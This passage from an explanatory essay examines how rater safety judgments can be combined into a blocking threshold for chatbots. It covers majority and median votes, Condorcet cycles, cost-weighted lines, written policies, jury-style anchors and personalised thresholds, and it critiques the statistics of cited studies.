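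The same thing happens on a scale with fixed ends. With the cut-offs we gave Ruth and Karl earlier, Ruth calls an answer unsafe when its severity is above 1.5, and Karl when it is above 4. If a developer blocks every answer with a mean score above 3 out of 5, the line falls at a severity of 2.5.

A majority vote applies the median threshold, because more than half of the raters flag a response exactly when its severity is above the middle threshold. Majority labels therefore respect the shared order. The proof takes two lines:

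$$\text{a majority flags } x \;\Rightarrow\; t_r < u(x) \text{ for more than half of the raters}$$

$$u(y) > u(x) \;\Rightarrow\; t_r < u(y) \text{ for those same raters} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{a majority flags } y$$

As with single labels, this holds only if the same raters judge both responses. Suppose a developer draws three of the five raters at random for each response. A panel then has a 30% chance of flagging a response at 2.5 and a 30% chance of passing one at 3.5, so the labels reverse the order of the two responses 9% of the time.

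Small panels also make split votes hard to interpret. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) uses data on hateful and offensive posts with three raters per post, and acknowledges that a two-to-one split could come from different thresholds or from one rater misreading the post.

The "anyone flags it" rule is more sensitive to mistakes, and it gets stricter as the panel grows. If each rater has a 2% chance of flagging a harmless response by accident, a panel of 50 will flag it 64% of the time.

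### When the majority goes in circles

Now suppose three raters disagree about the order of three responses: a racist joke, bad advice about medication, and instructions for picking a lock.

| Rater | Most harmful | Middle | Least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joke | Medication | Lock |
| 2 | Medication | Lock | Joke |
| 3 | Lock | Joke | Medication |

Raters 1 and 3 think the joke is worse than the medication advice. Raters 1 and 2 think the medication advice is worse than the lock-picking instructions. Raters 2 and 3 think the lock-picking instructions are worse than the joke. These majority judgments form a cycle, a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

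Moving a threshold can't fix this, because a threshold is a point on a scale, and no scale can put the joke above the medication advice, the advice above the lock-picking, and the lock-picking above the joke. The labels don't help either. If each rater flags only their worst response, each response gets one vote and the majority passes all three, while if each rater flags their worst two, the majority flags all three.

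Making one rater stricter than the others does separate the responses. If rater 1 flags two responses and the others flag one each, only the medication advice gets two votes. A majority vote then blocks the advice and passes the joke, even though most raters consider the joke worse.

A reward model would hide the problem. Each of the three responses wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives them the same score, although no rater thinks they are equally harmful.

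Not every disagreement about order produces a cycle. Three raters ranking three responses at random would produce one about 6% of the time.

### Who pays for a badly placed line

Where raters do share an order, a developer still has to pick a threshold, and any choice will be too lenient for some people and too strict for others. Suppose each rater loses $h$ for every unit by which the line is more lenient than they want, and $b$ for every unit by which it is stricter. The line $t$ with the lowest total cost satisfies

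$$F(t) = \frac{b}{b + h}$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of raters with thresholds below it. If the two mistakes cost the same, this is the median. If letting harm through costs three times as much as blocking too much, only a quarter of the raters should have thresholds below the line. For the five raters above, the best line would then be 2 instead of 3.

So a majority vote makes sense as a compromise if both mistakes are equally bad and the raters are the people harmed by them. Often the mistakes harm other people. Over-refusal harms users, such as a novelist who can't get help with a robbery scene. If the chatbot helps a real robber, it harms the victim, who took no part in the conversation.

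The same response can also be riskier for one user than for another. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) has an AI model score each response for a generic user and again for a user with a described vulnerability. If the line is set for the generic user, vulnerable users may bear most of the harm.

### A written policy

With a written, prescriptive policy, the developer chooses the line. People can read the policy in advance and dispute it. Its writers can also consider risks that no rater could see in a single response, such as thousands of people using the same kind of answer for political manipulation.

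The main objection is that the company imposes its own view on everyone. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's public rules for its models, addresses a version of this worry. It says OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society. Writing rules down makes the company's choices visible, but a rule about which answers on robbery to block still reflects somebody's judgment.

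Developers can ask the public to help write the rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) trained one model on principles drawn from public input and compared it with another trained on a developer's own principles. The publicly guided model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the topic positively instead of refusing. Two developers could therefore draw the same line for "unsafe" and still treat users differently, if one's chatbot refuses requests that cross the line and the other's reframes them.

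### Ranking by the public, conversion by a separate body

Sunstein and colleagues found that people agreed much more about how outrageous a company's conduct was than about the damages it should pay. They then proposed separating the two judgments. Jurors would compare the case with perhaps ten prepared scenarios, ranging from mild to egregious wrongdoing, and its score would be the number of milder scenarios plus one. A separate step would convert that score into dollars.

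Sunstein and colleagues described two ways to do the conversion. The first, "predictable populism", uses a formula based on a survey of what the wider population would award, updated perhaps every five years. In their data, this would have reduced unpredictability by a factor of 2.18. The second, "technocratic populism", gives the conversion to judges or officials who know what a given sum would do to a company.

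For AI safety, the scenarios would be anchor items. Suppose raters find a response worse than six of ten anchors, which gives it a score of 7. A policy body that blocks scores of 6 and above would block it. If the body later decided chatbots were refusing too much, it could raise the line to 8 without collecting new ratings. The body would not use the raters' own thresholds. Under a population formula, it would instead survey people about which anchors are unsafe and might adopt the median answer.

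Sunstein and colleagues saw several problems with their own scheme:

- Whoever picks the scenarios can influence the result. Very outrageous scenarios make an ordinary case look mild and lower its award.
- Jurors may reject the official ranking of the scenarios. For safety raters this would be an ordering disagreement, and the score would then depend on which anchors a rater considers mild.
- Jurors who learn the conversion formula may answer strategically. A rater who knows that the line is at 6 could place a response there just to get it blocked.

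For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. An AI model ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's written rules, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. Staff and AI models turned them into proposed rule changes. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others, and rejected some on grounds of principle or feasibility.

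Unlike the jury scheme, this process had people rank responses by preference, so the rankings didn't show which responses they considered unsafe. The company had to infer rules from the rankings and written explanations, and it never asked participants whether they supported the final proposals. It also focused on the preferences participants shared and left their disagreements for later work.

### The median rater

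The median is hard to manipulate. If the median threshold is below 4, a rater with a threshold of 4 can't make the line more lenient by claiming a threshold of 20, because the middle rater stays the same. The same exaggeration would raise the mean. The median also protects against a few careless raters who flag everything.

For the same reason, the median may not reflect a minority's thresholds at all. Suppose 80% of raters have a threshold of 3, and the other 20%, who belong to a group that the content often targets, have a threshold of 1. The median is 3, and it would still be 3 if the smaller group's threshold were −10. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that majority votes typically favour a Western, white and male perspective for this reason.

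Oesterling and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing models of different groups' labels with a model of the majority's labels. For most groups, they found rules that picked out responses the group called unsafe and the majority called safe. They suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's. An added rule can only make a response count as unsafe, so this moves towards the "anyone flags it" rule, with groups in place of individuals. It protects those groups from harm they notice, but gives no weight to a group that thinks the majority already blocks too much.

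The rule for handling disagreement also affects training results. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared five such rules. Keeping every rating reduced the trained model's toxicity by 0.242 on the paper's measure, averaging by 0.229, majority voting by 0.158 and requiring full consensus by only 0.039. These results favour keeping every rating if the goal is lower toxicity, but the model may not have come closer to what raters wanted, since a chatbot can also become less toxic by refusing too much.

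### A group's own line

A developer can instead decide openly whose judgment counts. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that predicts how each rater in a dataset would score a new comment, then combines the predictions for a chosen "jury" of raters. For example, a developer could put more women on the jury for misogynistic comments, so that the people most exposed to that harm have more say.

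Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for the system. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people found in the original dataset. The system classified 14% of comments differently from a standard classifier. Some of those differences may have come from the system's better predictions rather than the new juries.

The standard classifier was less accurate for some groups of raters than for others. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, its average error was 1.12 points for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. With the individual predictions, the errors fell to 0.65 and 0.62.

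But knowing a rater's groups reduces the error much less than knowing who the rater is. Across all raters, the average error was 0.90 for the standard classifier, 0.81 for a version that accounted only for each rater's groups, and 0.61 for the version that also accounted for who the rater was.

Even the small gain from groups may be misleading. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model on five sets of ratings, including the safety labels from DICES-350. Adding a rater's age, gender, race and education improved the model's predictions somewhat when its training data included other ratings by the same person, but the improvement nearly vanished for new raters. The gain came mostly from people with unusual combinations of traits, which effectively identified them as individuals. A developer who uses demographics to assign a new user a line should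 therefore expect little benefit.

### A separate line for each user

If groups are a poor guide, a platform could let each person have their own line. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test of this idea. The researchers asked 17,280 people in the United States to each judge 20 comments drawn from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They then compared the answers with Jigsaw's Perspective classifier, which scores each comment's toxicity from 0 to 1.

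With one common line, the classifier correctly predicted whether a person wanted to see a comment 37% of the time. With a separate line for each person, it was right 68% of the time, which the paper reports as an 86% improvement. With separate lines, 71.5% of participants got better results than the common line gave overall.

Much of that improvement probably has other causes. The paper describes no separate test data, so the researchers seem to have fitted each person's line and measured its accuracy on the same 20 judgments. Doing so inflates the measured accuracy. Suppose someone judges two comments and hides one at random. Half of the time, they hide the one with the higher score, and a line between the two scores matches both choices. Otherwise, the best line under the paper's method hides both comments and matches one choice. Accuracy averages 75%, even though the person's choices have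 nothing to do with the scores. The effect is smaller with 20 comments but doesn't disappear.

The common line was also a weak competitor. Kumar and colleagues chose it to maximise F1, which gives no credit for correctly leaving a comment alone, so it hid most comments. Let $\pi$ be the share of comments that participants wanted to hide and $f$ the share that the line hid. Only 35% of the hidden comments were ones that participants wanted hidden, which makes the accuracy

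$$1 - \pi - 0.65f + 0.35f = 1 - \pi - 0.3f = 0.37$$

Lines from 0.18 to 0.49 did equally well and would hide roughly 91% to 66% of the comments. That puts $\pi$ between 0.36 and 0.43, so a filter that hid nothing would have been right 57% to 64% of the time. The personal lines were right only 4 to 11 percentage points more often than that, before any correction for testing on the same judgments.

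Even that gain was partly automatic. Participants who hid no comments got a line of 1, the highest possible value, so the classifier was right about essentially every comment they saw.

For 21.6% of participants, the best line was 0, which hides everything. Some of them may have been very strict, but a line of 0 can also come from an ordering disagreement. Suppose someone sees comments with scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and hides the first and last. Hiding all three gives an F1 of 0.80, and hiding only the last gives 0.67, so the best line is 0 even though this person wanted to keep the second comment. This probably happened often, because participants' toxicity ratings had a correlation of only 0.39 with Perspective's scores.

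Kumar and colleagues also fitted lines for demographic groups. Accuracy improved by up to 20.6% for groups based on age, 10.8% for religion, 7.5% for gender and 5.4% for parenthood. It didn't change for politics or LGBTQ+ status, and it fell by 2.7% for race. These are relative changes, so the 20.6% improvement was a rise from 37% to 44%.

### Later tests of personal lines

Gordon and colleagues used the same ratings but tested their system on comments it hadn't seen, so their drop in error from 0.90 to 0.61 is better evidence that personal predictions work. Li and colleagues also tested their personal predictions on 50 prompts they had set aside. A written summary of a person's values helped GPT-4.1 less than that person's earlier scores did (average error was 0.233 with the summary and 0.196 with the scores). Both systems could also learn a person's order of harms, so neither result tests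 personal thresholds alone.

*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) gives each person ten thresholds, for qualities such as insult, dehumanisation and violence. It tests this approach on 100 raters from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, chosen to range from very strict to very lenient. A shared filter had an F1 score of 61.8. A single AI model given the personal thresholds reached 74.5, and a team of AI agents reached 81.5.

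An ordinary classifier without personal thresholds had scored 80.5 in another study of the same corpus, though probably against different labels. The comparison also covers 1,702 judgments by people who had made only 10 to 25 each, so it seems to have included judgments used to set the thresholds. In a separate test on later judgments, the personal systems still beat the common filter, even after two judgments per person.

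Personal thresholds can also lead to over-blocking. The best system missed only 2 of the 752 comments that people had called hateful, but it hid 311 of the 950 that they had considered acceptable. One cause may be that when a user hides a comment, the system lowers every threshold that is above the comment's score for that quality. Hiding a crude insult that contains no violence therefore also makes the system stricter about violence for that user.

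A person's own threshold also changes. According to *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025), what upsets people online depends on their state of mind and situation, and posts that distress them often contain something they value. The paper proposes altering the upsetting part of a post instead of hiding all of it.

Gajewska and colleagues warn that personal filters can shift moderation work onto the people who suffer most from abuse, because they would have to keep flagging it to teach the system. They propose that platforms enforce a basic standard for severe content and let users set their own lines only for cases that depend on context. Users could also adopt settings made by a civil society group they trust.

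A basic standard matters even more for chatbots. If Ruth wants her chatbot to avoid crude jokes and Karl doesn't, each can have their own line without affecting the other. But if Karl's line lets the chatbot help him plan a robbery, the person he robs had no say in where that line was set. Personal lines therefore suit harms that fall mainly on the user who sets them, while the developer still has to choose one line for everyone when the harm falls on other people.
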